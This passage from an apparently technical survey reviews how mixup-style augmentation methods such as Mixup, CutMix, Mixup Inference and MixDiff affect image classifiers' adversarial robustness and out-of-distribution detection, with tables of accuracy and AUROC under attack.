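| Ordinary | 84.20 | 18.05 | 91.85 |
| Mixup | 63.85 | 39.09 | 75.60 |
| CutMix | 88.88 | 10.95 | 69.04 |

On CIFAR-100, mixup made the classifier harder to fool but the detector much worse, while CutMix made the classifier easier to fool and the detector better. A developer who took resistance to attack as a sign of good detection would have picked the wrong method. On ImageNet, however, CutMix had the lowest error of the three under attack.

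Even for classification, the single-step result overstates how well mixup protects against attacks. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) tested a mixup-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with an attack that refines its changes over ten steps, under the same limit of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 5.5%, an error of 94.5%. Mixup therefore gave little protection against the ten-step attack, although this error is not directly comparable with the one Chun and colleagues reported because they used a different network.

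Pang and colleagues also checked whether the network's confidence could reveal the altered images. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than random guessing, which means altered images tended to get higher confidence than the originals.

### Mixup Inference and its re-evaluation

To improve on this, Pang and colleagues proposed Mixup Inference, a defense that blends the input with several other images at test time and averages the predictions. They expected blending to weaken the attacker's changes, since an image with 60% of the weight keeps only 60% of each change. They also expected the changes to be less effective on a random blend than on the image the attacker designed them for.

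On CIFAR-10, the paper's strongest network, trained on both blended and altered images, correctly classified 42.5% of attacked images. Adding Mixup Inference raised this to 63.3% when the attacker did not know about the defense, and to about 57% in the paper's own test with an attacker who did.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) repeated the evaluation with an attack designed against the defense, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network without Mixup Inference scored only 1.4 points lower, so almost all of the remaining robustness came from how the network was trained. According to the paper, a longer attack would probably reduce the 43.9% further.

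### MixDiff under attack

*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* tests MixDiff against attacks that make in-distribution images look out-of-distribution, and against the reverse. The theory is that the features an attacker adds are fragile and fade when another image is blended in. The attacker had full access to the CLIP model and could change each pixel by at most 1/255. The table gives AUROC in percent. "MixDiff alone" leaves out the entropy of the unblended image, which the usual combined score includes.

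| Data and score | No attack | ID inputs altered | OOD inputs altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 89.88 | 47.42 | 13.77 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-10, entropy with MixDiff | 90.64 | 54.71 | 31.77 | 8.84 |
| CIFAR-10, MixDiff alone | 88.16 | 61.00 | 40.28 | 20.45 |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 79.87 | 36.86 | 14.38 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-100, entropy with MixDiff | 81.11 | 50.31 | 31.40 | 9.08 |
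| CIFAR-100, MixDiff alone | 78.05 | 58.84 | 44.19 | 27.48 |

Adding MixDiff to entropy raised AUROC by 6 to 18 points under attack, compared with about one point without an attack. But every AUROC was still below 50% whenever the attacker altered the OOD inputs, so the detector usually ranked an OOD input as more familiar than an ID one.

MixDiff alone did better under attack than the combined score. This makes sense because the attack manipulates the entropy of the unblended image, which the combined score includes. When there is no attack, dropping that entropy lowers performance by 2 to 3 points.

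Even these figures probably overstate MixDiff's robustness. The attack targeted the model's output on the unblended image, and the paper reports no attack designed for the MixDiff score. MixDiff's blending weights are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so the average blend keeps half of the attacker's change. Mixup Inference also relied on blending to weaken the attacker's change, and nearly all of its benefit disappeared when attackers accounted for the blending.

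MixDiff's intended users have few other options, because they cannot retrain the model on altered images.

### Other mixing methods

RegMixup and MixOE appear to have no published detection results under deliberate attack. *Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that Pinto and colleagues did not evaluate RegMixup against adversarial changes. The survey also reports that PixMix reduced error by 3.9% under a multi-step attack on CIFAR-100, but that attack targeted the classifier, not the detector.
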